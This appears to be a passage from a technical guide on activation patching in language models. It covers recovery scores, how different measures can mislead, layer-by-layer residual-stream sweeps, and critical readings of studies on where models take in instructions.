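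Further ablations were consistent with the labels. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, removing one OR connection did little, and removing two ADDER connections did clearly more than removing one. But the sorting works only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. Otherwise, some ADDER connections get the wrong label.

Running both directions is therefore worthwhile, at least on the positions and layers that matter most to the conclusion. A state that shows up only under denoising probably has a backup elsewhere. Backups tend to compensate only partly (Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70%), so noising more often understates the effect of such a state than misses it completely.

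### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it registers | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit difference | The preference between two chosen answers | It can rise because a patch damages the wrong answer |
| Probability | Confidence in one answer | The same push looks large or small depending on the starting point |
| Flip rate | The share of prompts whose top answer changes | It misses every effect that stops short of a flip |
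| Rank | The place of the right answer among all tokens | It jumps at thresholds and stays still between them |
| KL divergence | How far the whole next-token distribution is from the clean one | It includes changes that have nothing to do with the frame |
| Judged free text | Whether a full reply shows the behaviour | It is slow and noisy, and depends on the judge |

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. Because the logits depend almost linearly on the final residual stream, a block can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so raising a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

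Probability also has a floor at zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found one such head in GPT-2 small by its effect on the logit difference. The head did not stand out when they measured probability, because the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run and no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03.

The choice of measure can affect which token seems to matter. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in matched factual prompts, the summed effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The early site may therefore look sharply localized in studies of factual recall partly because they measure probability.

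Questions with four options have no single wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted, so Poonia and Jain use the change in the correct letter's logit minus the average change over all four letters. This removes any effect that raises all four logits equally. But they do not divide the result by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so pairs with a small gap tend to score low whatever the mechanism. They report that patching has less effect for good/sharp than for other pairs, and attribute this to the two words' similar meaning. That explanation is reasonable, but without a normalised score, the result does not show that the early MLP blocks carry a smaller share of the difference for good/sharp.

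### The recovery score and its denominator

The recovery score expresses a patched result as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

R = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Take a logit difference between the answers that the two frames favour. Suppose it is +4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and a patch into the corrupted run raises it to +2.5. Then

R = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

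and the patch has restored three quarters of the gap. In this example, the preferred answer flips once the logit difference passes zero, at R = 0.33, so a flip rate would count a patch with R = 0.4 as a full success and one with R = 0.3 as a failure. For noising, the receiving run is the clean one, so R starts at 1 and falls as the patch breaks the behaviour.

A patch can also produce an R of 0.33 just by destroying the model's ability to tell the two answers apart, because the logit difference then goes to about zero and the formula gives 2/6. It is therefore worth checking whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's only fell.

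The score becomes unstable when the frames barely differ. Suppose a near-synonym pair gives +0.3 in the clean run and +0.1 in the corrupted run. A patched value of +0.4 then gives R = 1.5, and a patched value of 0 gives R = −0.5. An incidental shift of 0.15 in the patched value would change R by 0.75 here, compared with 0.025 in the first example, because the formula divides the shift by a gap of 0.2 rather than 6. If the clean value falls below the corrupted one, the sign of R also reverses.

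A few pairs with small gaps can dominate an average of R, the restored amount divided by the gap. If one pair has R = 0.75 and a gap of 6, and another has R = 4 and a gap of 0.2, their average R is about 2.4. Dividing the total restored amount by the total gap gives (4.5 + 0.8) / 6.2, or about 0.85, which describes the two pairs much better.

Setting a minimum gap in advance also helps. *What's in a Name?* requires a difference of more than 0.1 in probability between the prompts with real names and those with invented ones. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read values from bar charts, reports that no sample had a gap below one millionth. A cutoff that small prevents division by zero, but it would still admit gaps far smaller than ordinary noise. The study leaves R unclipped, which is good practice because clipping scores to the range 0 to 1 hides overshoot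 and instability. A minimum gap also removes the prompts on which the frame has least effect, so the experimenter should report how many it excluded.

### Behaviours that show only over many tokens

Apart from judged text, the measures above use only the next token, but a persona's tone or a refusal may take a whole reply to appear. Sometimes the first token is enough, as in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, which measures the preference for starting a citation by the logit difference between an opening square bracket and a full stop. This measure is precise and takes little compute, but it covers only the decision to start a citation. Measuring refusal by the first token can also mislead, because a reply that opens like a refusal may still go on to comply.

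Scoring two fixed replies takes the later tokens into account. The experimenter feeds the model each reply token by token, regardless of what it would have written itself, and adds up the log-probabilities:

S(a) = Σ log P(a_t | prompt, a_1 … a_(t−1))

The difference between the two sums then replaces the logit difference in R. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* does this because a number on a chart can span several tokens. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) applies a similar difference to whole preferred and rejected replies, but it patches between a base model and its tuned version rather than between prompts. The measure is continuous and needs no judge, but it shows only how the patch changes the model's preference between two given texts, and the model might not write either one.

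The remaining option is to patch while the model processes the prompt, let it write the reply, and judge the result. The code must switch the patch off once writing begins, or it will overwrite each new token's activations with old ones. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) used this method with Qwen3 models and IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as using no commas. For constraints that a model satisfied only with its reasoning mode on, or only with it off, the study patched one component at one layer and had the model write the full answer again. Patches restored between about 14% and 58% of the lost constraints on average, depending on the model and the type of constraint.

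However, these rates are hard to attribute to the patches. According to the paper's templates, switching reasoning off only adds tokens at the end of the prompt, so under a causal mask the activations before those tokens must be identical in both modes. The patches covered only that shared part, so apart from rounding they replaced activations with identical copies. The results fit this explanation. In the 4-billion-parameter model, patches to attention, MLP blocks and the whole stream each restored 40.0% of one class of constraint, and the gap between the two classes varied little with depth. Many of the restorations may have come from rounding differences that grew over thousands of generated tokens.

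In experiments on frames, the tokens that differ between the two prompts must therefore come before the patched positions. Any experiment that regenerates text also needs a control in which the receiving run gets its own activations back, because anything this control restores is not an effect of the frame.

Sorting the new replies by type also helps. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) measures the effect of each patch and also classifies the text the model then writes, for instance by whether it contains a full chain of reasoning. For a persona, the categories might be replies in character, ordinary replies and incoherent text. A single success rate would combine the last two, although only an ordinary reply suggests that the patch changed the frame and left the rest of the model working.

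## Patching the residual stream layer by layer and reading the curve

Once the prompt pair and the measure are ready, the usual first experiment is a sweep. The experimenter patches the residual stream at one layer and one set of positions, records the recovery score, and repeats this at every layer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and moving to single blocks, heads or connections later.

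### The sweep as an algorithm

Let h(i, 0) be the embedding at position i, and h(i, ℓ) the stream at that position after layer ℓ, up to the last layer L. For denoising, with S a set of positions, the procedure is:

```
run the corrupted prompt and record the measure
run the clean prompt, record the measure, and save h_clean(i, ℓ) for all i and ℓ
for each ℓ from 0 to L:
    for each set of positions S:
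        start a new run on the corrupted prompt
        after layer ℓ, replace h(i, ℓ) with h_clean(i, ℓ) for every i in S
        let the remaining layers run, and record R(ℓ, S)
```

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) writes a patched run as M(P | Φ), where M is the model, P is the receiving prompt and Φ is the list of locations that take a saved value. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so "after layer 5" and "before layer 6" mean the same vector. Papers that number layers from 0 may call it layer 4 or layer 5, which matters when comparing studies.

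For each S, the scores form a curve over the layers. Positions before the first frame token need no patching, because their states are identical in the two runs. If 60 tokens remain and the model has 16 layers, patching them one at a time takes 17 × 60 = 1,020 runs for a single pair of prompts. Many experimenters therefore patch a whole span, such as the role or the question, as one set. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead patch more finely, at three points in each layer (before attention, between attention and the MLP block, and after the MLP block), which helps to separate the contributions of attention and the MLP block.

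### Scores that follow from the architecture

Some of these scores follow from the way the model works, whatever the frame. Let F_ℓ stand for everything the model does after layer ℓ:

logits = F_ℓ(h(1, ℓ), …, h(n, ℓ))

The later layers get information about the prompt only through this row of vectors. If we patch every position, F_ℓ receives the clean row and produces the clean logits, so R = 1 at every layer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore call all-position patching uninformative, and patch the stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

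At layer 0, patching the frame tokens alone is enough to give R = 1. This is true by construction, as with the student prompts, because swapping the tokens' embeddings is the same as typing the other prompt.

The model computes the logits from the answer position alone, so after the last layer, patching that position gives R = 1 and patching any other position gives R = 0.

| Patched positions | After the embeddings (ℓ = 0) | In between | After the last layer (ℓ = L) |
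| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All frame tokens | 1 | measured | 0 |
| A later token, such as a full stop | 0 | measured | 0 |
| Answer position | 0 | measured | 1 |
| Every position | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The experimenter knows both ends of every curve in advance. A high early score at the frame tokens doesn't show where the frame is set, and a score near 1 after the first or second layer adds little, because attention has had few chances to copy the frame to other positions. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studies rewordings that keep a problem's meaning but flip the model's answer. It patches all the positions where two wordings differ and treats a high recovery rate as a sign that the failure is localised. In early layers, that rate would be high whatever had caused the failure.

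The fixed scores are good tests of the code. If patching every position gives a score other than 1, beyond rounding error, the patch is faulty. If only the layer-0 patch at the frame tokens scores below 1, the prompts probably differ at some other token. Both tests assume that the same model produces and receives the activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanges states between a base model and its fine-tuned version, so the layers after the patch have different weights, and even exchanging all positions may not transfer the whole difference.

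If the frame tokens are adjacent and we patch all of them after layer ℓ, their states stay clean through the remaining layers, because the tokens before them are the same in both runs and the causal mask hides the tokens after them. But the information that later tokens received from them up to layer ℓ still comes from the corrupted frame. Between the two ends of the frame-token curve, R therefore measures how much the answer depends on what the layers after ℓ read from the frame tokens. As ℓ grows, fewer layers remain to read the clean states, and the curve falls. The onset layer is the layer after which patching the frame tokens largely stops changing the answer.

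If we patch only a later token, such as the full stop after the role, it can attend to the corrupted role word in the next layer and take in the wrong role again. One remedy is to patch all the later layers too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) does this so that later layers don't suppress the signal. Patching the later layers changes nothing for adjacent frame tokens, because their later states are already clean. At the answer position it would make the sweep useless, since every patch would include the last layer and give R = 1. At the final token, that study patches only the query vector, which helps determine where the token attends, and leaves the residual stream unpatched.

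### A worked example

Take an invented 16-layer model with a logit difference of +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The prompts differ in one role word. We patch the role word, the full stop after it and the answer position, first alone and then in combination:

| After layer | Role word | Full stop | Answer position | Role word + full stop | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
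| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At layer 8, the role word scores 0.20 and the answer position 0.10. From these two positions alone, the frame would seem to have left the role word without reaching the answer position. The full stop scores 0.30, which explains only part of the gap.

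Patching the three positions together recovers 0.85, although their separate scores add up to only 0.60. An unpatched position in a denoising run still holds the corrupted frame. If we patch only the full stop, later heads may receive the clean role from the full stop and the corrupted role from the role word, and the two work against each other. A position can therefore hold a complete copy of the frame and still score low on its own. Patching every position at layer 8 would give 1, so the remaining 0.15 must depend on other tokens, probably those of the question.

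When only the role word is patched, the score falls below one half between layers 4 and 6, but when the full stop is patched as well, it does so only between layers 8 and 10. The early fall is therefore mostly the frame moving to the next token, and the frame reaches the answer position several layers later. Someone who patched only the role word would place the point where the model stops depending on the system prompt about four layers too early.

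Real sweeps show similar handovers. *From Reasoning to Answer* reports that patching a decisive token in a model's reasoning has less effect in the later layers, and that patching the tokens just before the answer begins to have an effect at similar depths. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies how a Llama model counts forward through weekdays, months and hours. Patching the starting day at its own token stops working after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that attention in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. The number of days to add reaches the last token earlier, at about layer 15. Two parts of one prompt can thus arrive at different depths, so a curve for the frame doesn't show when the content arrives.

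For textbook summaries, *Represented but misread* exchanged base and fine-tuned states at 12 layers between 2 and 32. From layer 12 onward, the states after the text carried the difference between the models. In earlier layers, the difference was spread across positions, and no single group of positions was enough to transfer it. When the base model received fine-tuned states at layers 6 to 10, patching the instruction before the text transferred 34% to 48% of the difference, about as much as patching the positions after the text. Exchanging all positions had the clearest effect.

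### Where keyword patches stop changing the answer

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, use the falling curve to find the depth at which a model turns from reading an instruction to carrying it out. They wrote three simple tasks and combined them into two-hop versions, in which the model needs the result of the first step to take the second. Only the keyword differs between the prompts of a pair. The examples below are theirs, slightly condensed:

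| Task | Content and fixed rule | Keyword | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key–Value | glyph: sigma, fruit: orange; return the requested field | glyph / fruit | sigma / orange |
| Quote Attribution | Jack suggests the park, Ben the river; say who wanted the place | park / river | jack / ben |
| Letter Selection | the word "moonlight"; return the selected letter | first / last | m / t |
| Key–Value, then Letter | color: indigo, animal: camel; return the first letter of the value | color / animal | i / c |
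| Quote, then Key–Value | Ava suggests the mall and has a cat, Omar the beach and has a dog; return the pet | mall / beach | cat / dog |
| Quote, then Letter | Leo suggests the river, Paula the library; return the first letter of the name | river / library | l / p |

Each prompt contains all the information needed to answer, so the tasks don't depend on facts stored in the model's weights. A fixed request for a one-word answer follows the keyword. The models were Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which have 16, 28 and 32 layers.

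At each layer, Pola and Balasubramanian copied the residual stream at the keyword from one prompt into a run on the other. They measured the flip rate, the share of items for which the model then gave the source prompt's answer. For every task and model, the flip rate was high from the earliest layers, then dropped and stayed near zero. The layer where it dropped varied with the task and the model. In the two-hop versions, the drop came at about the same layer as in the single tasks, with no consistent shift.

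They fitted a step to each curve to reduce it to one number, the onset layer. They split the layers into an early and a late group of at least two layers each, replaced the flip rates in each group with their average, and chose the split with the smallest sum of squared errors. The onset layer is the last layer of the early group.

As a control to rule out flips caused by generic effects of patching, they patched content tokens matched to the keyword in position and length. No answers flipped at any layer. However, the content comes before the keyword in all their example prompts, so the control replaced activations with identical copies and could not have flipped any answers, which makes it a check on the code, like the fixed scores.

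A better control inserts activations that differ from the recipient's but come from the wrong prompt. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which tests how models work out who does what in a sentence, subtracts the success rate of wrong-donor patches from that of correct-donor patches. In one instruction-tuned model, the difference rose from −0.05 at layer 20 to +0.37 at layer 26. The correct donor therefore did no better than the wrong one at layer 20, which a raw success rate would not have shown. For Key–Value, the wrong donor could be a prompt that asks for a third field.

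In Llama 3.1 8B, Pola and Balasubramanian also patched the last token of the prompt. The flip rate there was near zero before the onset and rose after it, but peaked lower than with the keyword patches. They take this as a sign that the instruction reaches the last token in a weaker, more compressed form.

The lower peak is odd, though, because the two curves should reach the same maximum at opposite ends of the network. Patching the answer position after the last layer must produce the source prompt's answer, just as patching the keyword's embedding does. A likelier explanation than compression is some detail of the set-up. For example, the sweep may patch the input to the last layer rather than its output, or chat-template tokens may follow the patched token. Either would make the lower peak poor evidence of compression. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) patches a single token to move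 models from an outdated answer to a newer one. In Llama 3.1 8B, its flip rate peaks at the final layer, as expected if that token is the answer position.

### Has the model internalised the instruction by the onset layer?

Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that by the onset layer the model has parsed and internalised the instruction, and that later layers execute it without re-reading the keyword. The drop in the flip rate is good evidence that the keyword's position loses most of its influence. Their broader conclusion needs more evidence, because the drop could have other causes.

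The most obvious alternative is that other tokens hold copies of the keyword's information. The answer still depends on the keyword after the onset, so that information must be somewhere, and the request for a one-word answer contains several tokens that could hold it. Pola and Balasubramanian patched only the keyword and the last token, not the tokens between them. Because the effect at the last token rose only after a delay, there may be layers where neither patch works well, as at layer 8 in the invented example. In those layers the model may still be using information from the prompt, but from different tokens. Punctuation is a natural place to look for copies, since earlier work had identified it as a memory aid and *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes its importance to the computation as surprising.

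One could test this by patching every token from the keyword up to, but not including, the answer position. If that patch still flips answers after the onset, later layers are still using information from those tokens. If it doesn't, the answer position already contains the information needed for the answer.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, ran a harsher version on four models and four tasks, replacing the states of previous tokens with, for instance, random vectors. Performance often fell only slightly or not at all when they did this in the last 30% to 50% of the layers, but it could fall to chance when they did it in earlier layers. *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* finds a similar point by blocking attention to the context from a given layer on, in models that include Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. So beyond a certain depth,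 models hardly depend on the earlier tokens. "Internalised" may well be right if the onset lies in the last third of a model, but copies are the better guess for an onset in the first half until someone runs the joint patch.

The threshold in a flip rate can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose R for the keyword falls in a straight line, from 1 at layer 0 to 0 at layer 10, so that each layer removes a tenth of the effect. Suppose also that the two prompts favour their answers equally strongly, so that a typical item flips at R = 0.5, and that the items' thresholds vary around this value with a standard deviation of 0.05:

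| After layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Flip rate | 100% | 100% | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The flip rate drops sharply between layers 4 and 6, although nothing special happens in the model there. At layer 6, patching the keyword still moves the logit difference by 40% of the gap, but judging by the flip rate, the keyword appears to have stopped mattering. The step fit cannot reveal this problem, because it returns a break for any curve. Applied to R itself over the 16 layers of such a model, it would place the break after layer 6, in the middle of the slope, with averages of 0.70 before it and 0.06 after it.

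This also happens in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the right answer jumps at around layer 15 and its probability at around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Plotting R or the logit difference for Pola and Balasubramanian's prompts would show whether the drop they report is as sharp as it looks.

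A continuous measure does not always give a smoother curve than a discrete one. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which studies how models act on the expertise they infer in a conversation partner, computed two measures on the same 48 pairs of runs. The overlap between the five most probable next tokens with and without the patch declined gradually, from 0.97 at the first layers to about 0.67 by layer 32. The change in the last layer's activations stayed flat until layer 8, then rose sharply. Both measures may be weak evidence about behaviour, since the divergence between the next-token distributions was only about 10⁻⁸. The drop in overlap perhaps reflects reshuffling among tokens the model would almost never produce.

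Copies and thresholds can also combine to produce a near-zero flip rate even when the model re-reads the keyword a good deal. For example, if the keyword supplies 40% of the effect and a later token supplies 60%, patching the keyword alone flips almost nothing.

Because the content precedes the keyword in these prompts, the model can look up the answer at the keyword itself. By the middle layers, the state at "glyph" may already contain "sigma", and a patch would then carry over the answer rather than the instruction. To test for this, one could take the source activations from a prompt in which the glyph is "omega". If the model then outputs "omega", the patch has moved the answer, and if it outputs the receiving prompt's own glyph, the patch has moved the instruction. A role word in a system prompt avoids this ambiguity because the question comes after it.

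The prompts in each pair also differ less than the word "instruction" suggests. In Key–Value and Quote Attribution, both prompts ask for the same operation, and the keyword only selects the item to look up. "First" against "last" in Letter Selection comes closest to a change of task. In the two-hop versions, the extra step is the same in both prompts, so the patch doesn't trace it. The similar onset there shows that the model doesn't need to return to the keyword when more work follows, but not that it handles the whole two-step instruction by that depth.

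Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, come closer to showing an instruction held ready for use, because they patched the last token, which receives the instruction. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a task whose prompts state something false, such as that the capital of France is London, tell the model either to ignore the context or to answer only from it, and ask for the capital. Patching the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at that token alone was enough to switch the answer in either direction.

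Patching attention outputs at every layer trivially reproduces the source run at that token, provided the token is the same in both prompts. Patching five layers out of 32 is well short of that. When Minder and colleagues decoded the last token's intermediate states after switching the model to answer from the context, "London" remained improbable until after layer 24. They infer that layers 12 to 16 bring in the choice between context and prior knowledge, and that later layers, especially layer 24, use it to load the answer. The curve can therefore rise at the answer position when an instruction arrives there, well before the model carries it out.

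### "Correct" and "incorrect" in Llama 3.2 1B

Naranjo Coronel, Demircan and Schulz (2025), in *How Does an LLM Process Conflicting Information In-Context?*, report an early effect and interpret it cautiously. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a true statement and a false one, for instance that the capital of France is Paris and that it is Berlin. The prompt continued with "Now I will give the correct answer." and ended with the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is". The corrupted prompt replaced "correct" with "incorrect". They patched attention and MLP outputs from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer and token position at a time, and computed R from the logit difference between the true and the false answer.

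Patching the swapped word had a strong effect in layers 2 to 9 of a 16-layer model, counting from 0. The effect of patching the final token grew stronger across layers 6 to 15. The authors attribute the early effect to the patch restoring the prompt to its uncorrupted state before further processing. They suggest that the late patch may simply bring the prediction closer to the clean run's.

The fixed scores strictly apply to the residual stream, but Naranjo Coronel and colleagues patched single blocks. Replacing one MLP output at layer 5 restores the prompt only in part, because the embedding of "incorrect" and everything the other blocks have added remain in the stream. Their explanation still holds in a weaker form, because the text before the swapped word is the same in both runs, so any difference between the blocks' outputs at that word comes from the word itself. A strong effect at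 layer 9 is more informative than one at layer 2, since it shows that a block more than halfway up the network still adds something at that word that later layers use.

The effects were larger when the false sentence came first. Naranjo Coronel and colleagues suspect that the model attends more to early tokens, but their evidence comes from only two facts, each tested in two orders. The effects may instead be larger simply because the gap in the denominator of R is smaller in that order.

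## Where a task instruction is gathered and used

A keyword patch shows how long later layers depend on the keyword, but not when the model processes the instruction. The model might already have summarised the instruction before reading the query, through the eager processing mentioned earlier. Or it might work out the task only once the query has arrived, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues call just-in-time processing. The causal mask prevents states before the query from using any information in it, so if one of those states carries the task by itself, the model must have put the instruction into usable form before reading the query.

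### Moving an instruction into a prompt that lacks one

Bigoulaeva and colleagues used two OLMo-2 models, one with 1 billion parameters (16 layers) and one with 7 billion (32 layers). They used each at three stages of training: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies, and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones. Each stage starts from the one before, so differences between stages come from the added training.

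Besides the comparative and antonym tasks described earlier, the experiments used a second contrastive pair (two instructions for the same query), which asks either for an animal's typical colour or whether the animal can fly. They also used four BIG-Bench tasks, including spotting sarcasm and counting objects, from that public collection of tests. Each experiment patched the filler token by copying in the state of the instruction's last token from the same layer, at either one layer or two at once.

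They measured the change in the right answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place among all tokens, 0.5 for second and 0.01 for hundredth. The largest average gains in the 1B models, with layers counted from 0, were as follows (where several settings tie, the table gives one):

| Task | Base | SFT | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym | 0.16 (layers 1 and 14) | 0.14 (layer 3) | 0.13 (layers 3 and 14) |
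| Comparative | 0.08 (layer 1) | 0.08 (layer 0) | 0.07 (layer 0) |
| Colour | 0.15 (layers 6 and 13) | 0.11 (layers 3 and 13) | 0.12 (layers 5 and 13) |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 (layers 4 and 8) | 0.05 (layers 3 and 7) | 0.04 (layers 3 and 7) |

These effects are small. If the answer starts far down the ranking, an average gain of 0.05 could mean that it rises to about twentieth place for every prompt, or to first place for one prompt in twenty. In the tuned 7B models, the best gain was 0.01 or less on two of the BIG-Bench tasks. The instruction vector therefore carries something the model can use, but patching one or two layers falls far short of restoring the behaviour.

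The 1B base model also does at least as well as the tuned ones, and much better on the flying question. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that a base model can build the same summaries of an instruction, and that tuning lets those summaries select how the model processes the query. The 1B gains support the first claim better than the second, though in the 7B models the tuned versions gained more.

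Probes gave much higher numbers. For each task, Bigoulaeva and colleagues generated 200 rephrasings of the instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the state at the last instruction token. Its accuracy was above 98%, including in the base model. The rephrasings rule out a probe that has learned one fixed wording, but instructions about animals and adjectives still tend to use different words, which the probe could be detecting. The state also had only a slight effect on the answer, even though the probe could identify the task from it almost perfectly.

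The patch tests whether the full stop's state is sufficient in a prompt with no other information about the task. In the full prompt, the query's tokens can also attend to the word "antonym", so the model may not need the full stop. One could test this by replacing the full stop's state in a complete antonym prompt with the state from the comparative prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

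### When two layers do more than the sum of their parts

In several cases, Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that patching two layers together helped more than the separate effects would suggest. They call this superadditivity. If f is the gain from a patch, two layers i and j are superadditive when

f(i and j) > f(i) + f(j)

Suppose that patching layer 3 alone raises the score by 0.01, patching layer 7 alone raises it by 0.04, and patching both raises it by 0.20. Patching layer 3 then adds 0.16 when layer 7 is already patched, but a one-layer sweep would show a gain of only 0.01, and most experimenters would ignore layer 3.

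The patch at layer 7 overwrites the filler's residual-stream state, including everything the patch at layer 3 led to at that position. The layer 3 patch can therefore add to the pair's effect only through query tokens that attend to the filler in layers 4 to 7. A patch at layer 7 alone comes too late to affect those layers, while a patch at layer 3 alone reaches them but leaves the filler with no instruction words to attend to afterwards, so later layers read a poorer version of its state than they would in the full prompt. This is an AND circuit of the kind described earlier, spread across layers.

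The published scores show that some pairs behave like this and others don't. All of these are gains in reciprocal rank in 1B models:

| Model and task | Layers | First alone | Second alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, can it fly? | 4 and 8 | 0.05 or less | 0.05 or less | 0.17 |
| SFT, can it fly? | 3 and 7 | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.05 |
| Base, colour | 6 and 7 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
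| DPO, antonym | 0 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The upper limits follow from the published list of the ten best settings, which includes single layers but none of these four. Layers 4 and 8 of the base model clearly have more effect together than separately. The margin for layers 3 and 7 of the SFT model is so small that it could be mostly rounding error. On the colour task, the combined effect of layers 6 and 7 is less than the sum of their separate effects, as it would be if they held overlapping copies. In the DPO model, layers 0 and 3 do worse together than either does alone.

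Bigoulaeva and colleagues nevertheless report that the inequality holds significantly for all models and tasks. They score each of 100 prompts 1 if the pair does at least as well as the sum and 0 otherwise, then apply a t-test. The t-values are all −985 or lower, as they would be if the proportion of 1s were compared with 50 instead of 0.5. With that comparison, proportions of 50% and 1% give t-values of −985 and −4,999, both of which appear in the results. The p-value would be tiny however many prompts satisfied the inequality. The t-value for layers 3 and 7 in the SFT model corresponds to 39 of the 100 prompts satisfying it. Pairs that include the last layer satisfy it almost automatically, because changing the filler after the last layer cannot affect the answer.

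Reciprocal rank can also create superadditivity by itself. In this invented case, each patch adds exactly 2 to the answer's logit:

| | No patch | Layer 3 | Layer 7 | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer's logit | 10 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Rank | 50 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Gain in reciprocal rank | – | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The two layers contribute independently to the logit, yet their joint gain in reciprocal rank is eight times the sum of their separate gains. Many tokens have middling logits and few have high ones, so the same increase in logit raises an answer's reciprocal rank more when the answer is already near the top. Logits are therefore better evidence for the non-linear interaction that Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer between the layers, but the logit results are mixed. On a BIG-Bench task about indirect answers, layers 0 and 1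 of the 1B base model raise the right answer's logit by 0.93 and 0.98 separately and by only 1.02 together. The paper acknowledges that raw logits also have a weakness, because a patch with a large norm can raise the logits of all tokens at once. Measuring the difference between the logits of the two contrastive answers would avoid both problems.

Early layers may contribute even if the curve for single-layer interventions at an instruction token is flat, so it is still worth testing for superadditivity, where intervening on two layers together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Testing every pair adds 120 settings in a 16-layer model and 496 in a 32-layer one, which is feasible for a single token position.

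### Tracing paths from the instruction to the answer

Methods that judge one component at a time may miss two layers that work jointly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore traced how information travels from the instruction to the answer without intervening on the model. For a given input, they treated each non-linear step as a linear map that equals or approximates it at that input. For instance, a ReLU unit in an MLP block either passes its input on or blocks it, and they held that on-or-off state fixed. The computation then becomes a sum of paths, each running from one prompt token through particular layers and heads to the output. They counted the paths that would by themselves put the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

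There are far too many paths to check them all, so at each step Bigoulaeva and colleagues followed a head only to the token it attended to most. They later repeated the analysis with the two and three most attended tokens, on fewer prompts. Memory limits restricted this work to the 1B models.

In most cases, more high-ranking paths started at the last token of the instruction than at any other token. The flying task was an exception. Its instruction has two sentences, the second a request to print "yes" or "no", and more high-ranking paths started at the first full stop than at the last. The model seems to summarise each sentence as it ends, so patching at the last full stop may have missed the better summary.

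For most of the contrastive tasks, the heads along these paths were nearly the same in the first two layers and diverged later. Bigoulaeva and colleagues take this to mean that early layers build the instruction vector with general-purpose components, and that the vector then selects the circuit that processes the query.

Following only the most attended tokens weakens the evidence for the second half of that account. A head can spread its attention over many tokens, and the one with the highest weight need not supply the information that matters. When tracing followed two tokens instead of one, the set of active heads stayed much the same in layers 0 and 1, with an overlap of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was only 0.18 to 0.27 in layers 4 and 5, and 0.24 to 0.48 in the last two layers. Which later heads count as active therefore depends heavily on how many tokens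 the tracing follows, and these are the heads that should distinguish the tasks. Ablating the heads that appear only for one instruction would be a stronger test of circuit selection.

### Carrying a request into another context

At the answer position the evidence for a portable task state is much stronger. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied prompts that consist of a context and a request about it, such as a story and a question. They copied the residual stream at the answer position from one prompt to another. Suppose that the source prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while the receiving prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. The patched model can then give three telling answers:

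| Answer | What the patch carried over |
| --- | --- |
| Bob | Nothing that matters |
| Paris | The request, which the model applied to the new story |
| Valencia | The finished answer |

This design separates moving an instruction from moving an answer, which the keyword patches in the Key–Value task could not do.

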